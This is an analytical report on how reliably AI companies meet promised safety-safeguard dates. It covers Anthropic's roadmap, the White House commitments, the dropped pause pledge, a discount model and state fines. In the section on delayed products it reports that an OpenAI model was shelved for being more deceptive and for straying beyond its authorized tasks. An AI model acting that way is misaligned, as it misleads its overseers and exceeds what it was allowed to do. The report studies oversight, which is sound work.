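| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | Feb 19 | Apr 1 | High | None | Two under way by Apr 2 |
| Publish policy proposals | Feb 19 | Jul 1 | None stated | None | Finished by Jul 8 |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | Feb 19 | Oct 1 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Reworded Jul 10 | Retired Oct 19 with part undone |
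| Beat outside bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks | Feb 19 | Jan 1, 2027 | Moderate | None | Finished Oct 6 |
| Plan and cost a very secure way of working (phase 1) | Apr 2 | May 15 | None stated | Moved to Sep 30 | Prototype built, without physical controls |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to a particular model | Apr 2 | Sep 30 | None stated | Renamed | Finished Sep 30 |

Anthropic clearly finished three of the seven goals by their original dates. It finished another two within about a week of their targets, but its wording ("by April 2nd", "by July 8th") leaves open whether they were slightly late. The security prototype was 138 days late, and Anthropic retired the constitution goal before finishing it. This is a respectable record for a research company working on new problems, and much better than the record for drug studies in children.

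However, the goals were not equally hard. To meet two of those due in April, Anthropic only had to write a report and choose some projects. The second step of the data retention goal was to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that there would not be one. Anthropic did the latter on May 5. A company can hardly fail a goal like that, and one of the current goals has the same form. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic will either publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

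The jailbreak goal concerned red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weak points. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best submissions from its bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took only 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounty hunters, though finding weak points quickly is useful only if someone then fixes them. The original goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only the biological classifiers.

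The security prototype is harder to grade. Only ten days before the May 15 deadline, Anthropic moved it to free staff for other security work. The company had also come to doubt that the isolated networks in the plan were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". A sensible manager might well have made the same choice, but an outsider who had relied on the May 15 date would still have been wrong.

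The page also misstated the new date. From May until July 29, the main text said September 15, although the change log said September 30. An outsider who had noted only September 15 could have mistaken the correction for a second delay. Copies of old pages help prevent such mistakes, and Anthropic deserves credit for keeping its own archive.

### The constitution goal

Claude's constitution sets out the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow. Anthropic promised to keep the public version current, check a sample of its training data against the constitution, and assess whether its models followed it. It also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were safe, for example by checking whether its tests could detect models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

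It kept the document current, reported all its model assessments, and used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as it had hoped. But it stopped the routine checks of training data after they found nothing new, and it admitted that it had not red-teamed its arguments as extensively as intended.

Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest of the assessments, which seems to include the red-teaming. The interpretability work nevertheless went better than the red-teaming. This suggests that the company had thought harder about scientific obstacles than about whether staff would have time for the work. One case is no reason to ignore Anthropic's confidence levels, especially since it met both of its other high-confidence goals roughly on time.

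Anthropic also changed a deadline within the goal, though the target date in the table stayed the same. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it said the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new version. It called this a clarification, but the public may have to wait longer to see the document because training comes before deployment.

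### Who sets the goals and who grades them?

Anthropic sets its own goals, decides when it has met them and can change them. It also removes some details from the public version of the goals, although its employees and board see the full text. Its policy requires it to discuss missed goals in regular risk reports, and it commissions an outside review about once a year. But that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

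GovAI compares this to a student grading their own homework. So far, though, Anthropic has been fairly candid, reporting missing physical controls and thin red-teaming that nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about. The choice of goals leaves more room for bias. Karnofsky says the staff looked for targets that were "ambitious but achievable" and asked the people who would do the work whether it was doable. That is good management, and it should produce a good record of meeting deadlines. But the same staff thought that protecting a model from the best-resourced governments was not achievable soon, so the roadmap has no date for it. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the record about how long the hardest safeguards will take.

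Five goals were still open in October, according to Anthropic. A policy proposal on outside evaluators embedded in AI companies is due on December 15, 2026, and the paper on pace is due in January 2027. Two harder goals are due on January 1, 2027. One is to build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and the other is to keep central records of all important AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior. The largest goal, a long list of security improvements, is due on July 1, 2027. The due dates for the last three goals have not changed since February.

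A safeguard delivered on time could still come too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it says it expects to have accomplished "most" of its goals by then. But its big security goal is due some months later. If the models arrive that early, they would be running before the improvements are finished, even if Anthropic meets its schedule.

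### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labeling AI-generated content. None of the commitments had a deadline. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey of AI promises, graded all 16 companies.

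They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they asked whether a company had a program to detect threats from insiders. A company scored 1 on a question if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes, and 0 otherwise. They gave 480 grades in total, based on information the companies had released by the end of 2024.

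| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest-scoring company | 83% |
| Average company | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest-scoring company | 13% |
| Average on securing model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to protect their weights.

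A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so these figures don't show that companies kept only about half their promises. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. They also have good reason not to publish security details, which could help someone steal their model weights. Some of the companies largely don't develop models and may have had few weights to protect.

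The scores don't measure timeliness either. A company that acted within a week of signing gets the same score of 1 as one that acted in December 2024. Apple had about five months before the cutoff and the first signers had about 17, so part of the gap between Apple and OpenAI may be due to Apple having less time. The White House said the companies would act "immediately", but it set no deadlines and provided no way to check whether they did.

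Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making such a commitment, companies should report what they have done. That would give outsiders a date to check, and a company that had done nothing would have to say so or miss the deadline.

### When a company changes the rule

Changing a safety rule can leave the public as unprotected as delivering a safeguard late, but a record of missed deadlines would include only the late safeguard. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training stronger models if its safety procedures could not keep up. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped that requirement. The company kept its existing safeguards and had not missed any deadline.

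Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies went ahead, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected, and that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

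Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have safeguards against state-backed attackers ready by then, unless the company paused or did something equally drastic, potentially for years. Under the old policy, the models would have had to wait for those safeguards.

Karnofsky also thought the rule was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold it wasn't ready for, it would have to stop, so its staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls. But carmakers in the 1970s had a similar reason not to learn too much about what they could achieve. Removing the penalty for an unwelcome finding should make companies more honest about what they find.

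Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise.

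Anthropic's old policy was never as firm as many people believed. GovAI points out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version, in 2024, extended this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI had therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and after some initial dismay it decided that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not honor. Zvi, a much harsher critic, agreed that breaking it openly was better than quietly changing the rule just before a release. He objected more to the new policy, because it doesn't require anything to happen before Anthropic can release a model.

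The critics' point is more useful for deciding how far to trust a promise, though Karnofsky may well be right that the new policy is better for safety. Anthropic changed the rule because it expected compliance to become extremely burdensome, which is when outsiders most need a promise to hold. The text had always included an exception for reckless rivals, so a careful reader in 2024 could have discounted the promise before the company withdrew it.

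Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model able to automate AI research and a clear lead over its rivals, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its leading rivals can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers the situation it worries about most, a close race with careless rivals. In April it added that it might pause in other cases too, but it did not promise to.

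The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Congress moved the carmakers' deadlines in the 1970s after public debate, and the FDA makes a record when it releases a drug company from a study. But an AI company can rewrite a voluntary rule by itself, so outsiders need to keep the old text and count the change as a separate outcome. Grading companies only against their current rules would let them improve their records by dropping promises.

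### When the product waits

In the autumn of 2026, two companies delayed products for safety reasons. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

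On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

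These delays are stronger evidence of a company's intentions than a page of goals, because a company gives up sales when it holds back a model. When safeguards are late, delaying the model also makes the company bear the consequences rather than the public. Anthropic made its decision nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without binding itself to do so. But customers and regulators could not have counted on either decision, and each company set the standard its own models had to meet.

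"Until the filters improve" is also a condition rather than a date, so Anthropic cannot be late in meeting it. Neither company's decision would therefore appear in a tally of missed safeguard dates. OpenAI's would count as a failure in a tally of missed product launches, although releasing the model in October would have been worse.

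## How large a discount should an AI safeguard date carry?

Nobody has tracked enough AI safeguard dates to calculate a discount directly from past results. An outsider can still estimate one, much as ERCOT did for Texas data centers, as long as no two corrections account for the same error. The estimate must include the probability that the safeguard is delivered at all, as well as the likely delay. Both will differ between a safeguard that only requires writing a policy and one that depends on solving an open problem.

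### Building the estimate

An outsider starts with a reference class of past promises. Homes England, the British government's housing agency, says the advantage of this method is its "external" view, which is based on how past projects went rather than on what the people running the new one expect. Choosing the class means trading similarity against sample size. Large AI companies' filters against biological misuse would closely resemble a new filter, but there may be only three or four of them, while there are thousands of software projects in general that resemble it much less.

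Within the class, the outsider follows a whole cohort and writes down in advance what will count as delivery. Delivery can be hard to define. The largest open goal on Anthropic's roadmap is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, and people could reasonably disagree about whether 60 percent is enough. In October 2026 the company also added goals for the physical security of data centers and for platform security, so the list is now longer than the original.

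Some promises will still be open when the outsider does the sums. Statisticians call these cases censored: a safeguard that is 200 days overdue has a delay of at least 200 days, but nobody knows the final figure. Leaving them out makes firms look faster than they are. Suppose six late safeguards arrived an average of 60 days late, and four others are still missing after 200 days. If all four will arrive eventually, and a late safeguard is equally likely to turn up on any given day, the best estimate of the average delay is the total number of overdue days divided by the number of arrivals:

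(6 × 60 + 4 × 200) / 6 = 193 days

That is more than three times the average for the six that arrived. But if some of the four never come, 193 days is too long an estimate for the others. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who may relapse late or not at all, so they use a cure model, which estimates the share who never relapse separately from the timing for everyone else. An outsider should likewise estimate the chance that a safeguard arrives separately from how late it will be. A promise that the firm has openly dropped counts as a failure, not a censored case, because it no longer has the same chance of arriving as the rest.

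The last step is to adjust the result for the firm's own record.

### The chance of protection on a given day

Let *D* be the promised date, counted in days from now. Let *A* be the share of comparable safeguards that arrive on time, *L* the share that arrive late, and *N* the share that never arrive as promised, so that the three add up to 1. Let *m* be the average delay of the late ones. If nothing arrives early, the chance that the safeguard is in place on day *t*, once the promised date has passed, is:

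*A* + *L* × (1 − e^(−(*t* − *D*)/*m*))

The exponential term again assumes that a late safeguard is equally likely to arrive on any given day, however overdue it is.

Suppose a firm promises a safeguard in 90 days. In this made-up reference class, 40 percent of safeguards arrive on time, 40 percent arrive late by an average of 180 days, and 20 percent never arrive as promised. The chance of protection on day 270 is:

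0.40 + 0.40 × (1 − e^(−180/180)) = 65 percent

The expected time without protection in the first *H* days is:

*D* + *N* × (*H* − *D*) + *L* × *m* × (1 − e^(−(*H* − *D*)/*m*))

Over a year, this comes to 90 + 55 + 56 = 201 days. The firm had announced the first 90, the chance that the safeguard never comes adds 55, and the chance that it comes late adds 56.

The chance that the safeguard will never arrive also rises the longer it is delayed. On day 1 it is 20 percent. If the safeguard misses day 90, only the late and abandoned cases remain, and the chance rises to 33 percent. If it still hasn't arrived by day 270, the chance is 58 percent. So a firm that is six months overdue and says "nearly ready" should get less credit than it got at the start, unless it can show new test results.

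The formula treats a safeguard as either present or absent. To allow for safeguards that arrive but work less well than promised, the outsider can multiply the result by the share of the promised effect that delivered safeguards usually achieve. If that share is 80 percent, the expected protection on day 270 is 52 percent of what the firm promised. The share should be calculated only from safeguards that did arrive. Otherwise the missing ones are counted twice, as may have happened in ERCOT's calculation.

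### Which input matters most?

The table changes one input at a time. In the last row, the safeguards that do arrive are still split evenly between on time and late.

| Change | Unprotected days in first year | Unprotected days in first three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 363 |
| Promised date moves from day 90 to day 180 | 263 | 435 |
| On-time share falls from 40 to 20 percent, and the rest of those arrive late | 230 | 399 |
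| Average delay doubles to 360 days | 222 | 426 |
| Share that never arrives doubles to 40 percent | 242 | 546 |

The promised date matters most in the first year, but the outsider already knows it. Of the inputs that have to be estimated, the share of safeguards that never arrive is the most important, and over three years it matters more than anything else in the table.

The chance that a safeguard never arrives is the hardest part to estimate, because firms seldom announce that they have given up and published averages of delay leave these cases out. In the illustration, the safeguards that do arrive are 90 days late on average. An outsider who simply added 90 days would expect full protection from day 180, which is only 21 days too optimistic over one year but 183 days too optimistic over three. Finding out what became of old promises is therefore usually more useful than refining the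 average delay.

### What can seven goals establish?

The outsider combines the firm's own record with the group's as before, giving the group's the weight of four past promises. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update. If the group meets half its dates, a firm that has met *k* of *n* dates gets an estimate of:

(*k* + 2) / (*n* + 4)

Anthropic had closed seven roadmap goals by October 2026. It clearly met the original date for three of them and may have met it for two more, so the same method puts its true on-time rate between three and five out of seven.

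| Record | Estimated chance of meeting a date | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | 14–86% |
| 3 of 7 | 45% | 22–70% |
| 5 of 7 | 64% | 39–85% |
| 7 of 7 | 82% | 61–96% |
| 50 of 70 | 70% | 61–79% |

The estimate is 45 percent if two goals that may have been a few days late count as missed, and 64 percent if they count as met. Leaving out the goal on Claude's constitution, which Anthropic partly achieved and then retired, raises these figures to 50 and 70 percent. Even a record of seven dates met out of seven would be consistent with a firm that misses more than a third of its dates in the long run.

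The ranges should be wider because the goals varied widely in difficulty and were not independent, while the formula assumes they were equally hard and independent. In May, Anthropic postponed its secure prototype to speed up its largest security goal, so one date slipped partly to protect another. Anthropic also graded all seven goals itself.

None of this is a reason to prefer firms that publish no dates. A firm with no record gets the group's average, with the widest range in the table.

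### Borrowed starting values

The best-known official correction for late projects is a table in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, guidance for British officials who appraise public spending. The table lists how much to add to a project's expected duration.

| Type of project | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% | 25% |
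| Non-standard buildings | 2% | 39% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10% | 54% |

The upper figure is the average overrun for past projects of that type, measured at the outline business case stage, not a worst case. Officials start with that figure and reduce it only in proportion to the causes of delay they have dealt with, and only on independently verified "clear and tangible evidence". A 90-day software safeguard would start at 139 days. If the firm could prove that it had dealt with the causes of half the usual overrun, the estimate would fall to 114 days. This is a good rule for AI safeguards whatever the percentages are, because the firm has to provide evidence to get a smaller discount.

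The percentages date from a review of public projects that Mott MacDonald (2002), an engineering consultancy, carried out for the Treasury. The web page for HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) lists no update since publication. In the 2026 edition of its main manual, HM Treasury tells public bodies to measure their own past forecast errors first and to use the generic figures only if they have no such measurements. The transport department has had separate guidance since *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out how to adjust its estimates, but there is no similar guidance for AI safeguards.

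The Treasury's table also gives percentages for cost overruns but none for benefits that fall short, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data to recommend any. The duration figures don't account for projects that never finish, so an outsider who used them alone would set *N* to zero.

The drug and grid records do include failures. Only 46 percent of confirmatory drug trials and 24 percent of required studies in children finished on time. In Texas, 55 percent of the demand that utility officers had vouched for was in service soon after it was due. But these figures don't distinguish late promises from failed ones, so they suit *A* better than *N*.

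It is also unclear whether to borrow a delay as a number of days or as a proportion of the planned time. Large Texas customers started about 220 days late, and a data center there takes 1.5 to 2.5 years to build. If data centers were typical of those customers, the delay was 24 to 40 percent of the building time. For a safeguard planned to take 90 days, applying that percentage gives a delay of three to five weeks, while applying the full 220 days gives more than seven months.

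The few AI cases support the longer figure. Anthropic's secure prototype was 138 days late on a plan of 43 days, and xAI's safety framework was 102 days late on a plan of about three months. These cases are weak evidence, since both drew attention because they were late. Still, short plans would plausibly slip by a large percentage, because a company that moves its engineers to something more urgent loses a few months whether the original plan was for six weeks or two years.

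### Why none of them fits

Construction runs late mostly for reasons that better planning could fix. For specialist buildings, HM Treasury's guidance attributes 22 percent of the usual overrun to an inadequate business case, 8 percent to innovation and 4 percent to technology. But a firm that plans perfectly can still fail to solve an open research problem, because there may be no method that works, and this is a reason to raise *N* rather than add more weeks.

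Software is quicker to ship than cars or drugs. A carmaker in the 1970s needed about two years to prepare production for a new model, and a drug company has to find patients for its trials. In June 2026, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to update the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and get the government's controls lifted. AI also now does more of the work, such as looking for jailbreaks. The average delay for a software safeguard could therefore be much shorter than for a drug trial.

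But the ability to ship quickly also gives outsiders reasons to doubt a promised date. A firm that can ship in a day can release a weak version on the due date and call it finished. A team of six can also easily drop a half-written monitoring tool, whereas a company that has poured concrete for half a data center has a strong reason to complete it.

### A slip measured in capability

Unlike the products in the older cases, AI models keep improving while a safeguard is late, so an outsider should record how much their capabilities grew during the delay as well as how many days it lasted.

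METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, has a measure that helps with this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

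If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a slip of *s* days multiplies it by 2^(*s*/89). A three-month slip doubles it, and the 180-day average delay in the illustration quadruples it. At the older pace, the same slips would multiply it by only 1.3 and 1.8.

Late days are therefore worse than early ones. Suppose, crudely, that harm on an unprotected day is proportional to the time horizon of the best models then available. If the firm kept its 90-day promise, the public would bear the harm of 130 unprotected days at today's capability. Under the illustration, it would bear the harm of about 825 such days in the first year. The firm's date understates exposure by a factor of 2.2 in calendar days, and by a factor of more than six when days are weighted by capability. The true relation between time horizon and harm is unknown and surely less regular than assumed here, but the calculation shows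 how much an average in days can understate harm when the longest delays coincide with the strongest models.

### How good is that yardstick?

METR's figures for the newest models are uncertain. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

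Doublings of an AI time horizon also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, where current models are, the usual relation between task length and difficulty held up better.

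The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Calculating how much time horizons grow during a safeguard's delay requires only the doubling time, so the larger uncertainty in their level doesn't affect the result.

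A more serious objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. If AI's ability to do real work is growing more slowly than the trend, a three-month slip spans less real progress than the doubling time suggests. The objection probably matters less for safeguards against hacking, since breaking into a system is often more like a self-contained test than a research project is.

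Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Forecasting how capable AI will be on the delivery date is hard even for specialists. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

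Counting releases is simpler, though it doesn't measure how much better each model is. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted flagship models from seven AI companies. Across all seven, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If each company released equally often, each would have released a new flagship about every 106 days in 2025 and every 55 days in the first half of 2026. A safeguard that is three months late will therefore usually have to protect at least one model that did not exist on its due date. An outsider should count the safeguard as in place only for models that somebody has tested it on.

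### Suggested ranges

The ranges below are judgments that draw on the AI promises described earlier and on the drug and grid records, but they can't be calculated from those sources. They apply when a firm wants permission to sell or release something now and promises a safeguard within about a year. The last column applies the formula to the best and worst figures in each row and rounds the results to the nearest 5 percent.

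| Type of promise | On time | Never as promised | Average delay if late | In place 180 days after the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document, such as a safety framework | 50–75% | 5–25% | 2–6 months | 65–95% |
| Engineering control, such as a misuse filter or monitoring system | 30–60% | 10–30% | 3–9 months | 50–85% |
| Unsolved research problem | 10–35% | 30–60% | 6–18 months | 20–55% |

Writing a document poses no technical obstacle, so most failures depend on a company's willingness, which varies a great deal. Anthropic finished its report on data retention early, but only one of the four graded companies that still owed a framework after the Seoul summit published it on time. For a company with no track record, even the worse end of the row may be too optimistic.

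Among engineering controls, Anthropic's tool for checking which model produced an output was running on real traffic by its due date. Anthropic's secure prototype and OpenAI's Media Manager missed theirs. The illustrative split (40 percent on time, 40 percent late, 20 percent never) falls inside this row.

The research row has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI broke up its alignment team, but that was a failure to supply resources, not proof that the problem was too hard. Anthropic warned that automated jailbreak-finding was "a research problem and progress may be hard to predict", then finished 87 days early. It had a technical path in mind from the start, which probably made the goal easier than most.

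Firms will want to describe research problems as engineering. A safeguard that nobody has made work on a comparable model should count as research and go in the bottom row, however confident the firm's engineers are. Within a row, it makes sense to follow the Treasury's approach of starting at the unfavorable end and moving up as the firm produces evidence that an outsider has checked.

### The case against any number

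Some people would rather not put a figure on the discount, and they have a good case. The reference class is tiny, it includes many promises that became known because they failed, and most of the rest come from one company. HM Treasury warns that estimating the probabilities of different scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy". A table of percentages looks like a measurement even when the text above it explains that it isn't one, and officials may keep using it long after the technology has changed.

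A probability can also make a bad situation sound tolerable. "65 percent protected" means a 35 percent chance of having no safeguard, not partial protection. Those odds are a poor basis for releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one failure may do catastrophic harm even if most launches go well.

An official who declines to choose a discount still has to decide whether to rely on the promised date. Planning around the date as stated means applying a discount of zero, which the record of drug trials and data centers does not support. A rough range is better, provided nobody treats its midpoint as a finding.

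The official can also use the ranges without settling on a figure. HM Treasury's guidance on optimism bias recommends looking for switching values, the points at which a decision would change. If wrongly trusting the date would do nine times as much harm as wrongly doubting it, the chance that the date holds has to exceed 90 percent to justify relying on it. No row in the table comes close, so the official can refuse to rely on the date without arguing about whether the right figure is 30 or 60. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. The whole range for a document is above that threshold, and the whole range for a research problem is below it. Only the range for an engineering control spans the threshold, and in that case the official would learn more by asking to see the prototype than by adjusting the estimate.

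## Which enforcement designs suit AI safeguard dates?

An official who has discounted a company's promised date for a safeguard still has to decide what happens if the company misses it. Under American state law at the end of 2026, a company that misses its date faces at most a fine, and often no penalty.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no date by which any safeguard must exist. A late safeguard therefore violates the duty to follow the framework only if the framework promised it. The state's Attorney General can then sue for up to $1 million per violation.

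Under SB 53, a company that expects to miss a date can change its framework first. It has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good. A company can also leave dates out from the start. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. Gallagher found that this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

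SB 53's ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid because it covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in its framework or elsewhere. A company that called a safeguard "on track" when its managers knew otherwise could be liable. Navistar was accused of misleading its investors in a similar way. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, including forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

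The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of this, including the 30-day rule. The state can enforce it from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act also creates an office that can write further rules. State senator Andrew Gounardes has introduced one bill to set minimum standards for the frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026) and another on outside verification that companies follow them.

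The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts similar duties on its signatories. A signatory that changes its framework must give the new version to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act behind the code, adopted in 2024, allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has missed its own deadlines. The Act called for the code by May 2, 2025, but the code appeared on July 10. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. That was a fair reason for a delay, but companies that had prepared early got nothing for doing so.

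### What the federal bills would add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

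| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A company needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, with tests before internal use as well as public release |

A regulator that can block releases can hold a model back until its safeguard is ready. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commerce Department had Claude Fable 5 suspended in June and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

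The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If a safeguard is six months late, such a limit may protect people better than a fine, because the models would have advanced less by the time the safeguard is ready. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

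The proposal's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 89 days, it would double six times before then.

Companies are also lobbying over these rules, and Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

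### How large would a fine have to be?

A fine deters a company only if it expects to lose more by releasing a model early than it gains. Let *G* be the company's gain from each day of selling the model without the promised safeguard, and let *p* be the chance that the company is caught and made to pay. The fee per day that cancels the gain is:

*F* = *G* / *p*

Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher. That is about $55 million a day, so California's maximum fine equals 26 minutes of revenue. Revenue somewhat overstates what a company loses by holding back a new model, because it can still sell its old ones and running a model costs money. The table is based on a guess that early release adds between 1 and 10 percent of revenue after costs.

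| Gain as a share of revenue | Gain per day | Fee per day if *p* is 90% | Fee per day if *p* is 50% | Fee per day if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | $1.1 million | $5.5 million |
| 5% | $2.7 million | $3.0 million | $5.5 million | $27 million |
| 10% | $5.5 million | $6.1 million | $11 million | $55 million |

A single $1 million fine cancels less than two days of gain, even in the case where the gain is smallest. The real gain may be larger than any of these figures, because a company that fears losing its lead may value a month's head start at far more than a month's profit.

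The next table shows how long a delay each maximum fine would offset in the 5 percent case, if the company were certain to pay. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was a stricter forerunner of SB 53, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It would have capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). The table assumes a model that took $1 billion of computing power.

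| Law | Maximum fine | Days of gain canceled |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.4 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 1 |
| RAISE Act before amendment, later violation | $30 million | 11 |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 37 |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 110 |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 219 |

A court might make SB 53 tougher than it looks, because the law caps fines "per violation" without saying whether a safeguard that is 90 days late counts as one violation or 90. If the court counted each day and fined the company $1 million for it, the expected fine would exceed the gain in the 1 percent case even if the company had only a 60 percent chance of paying.

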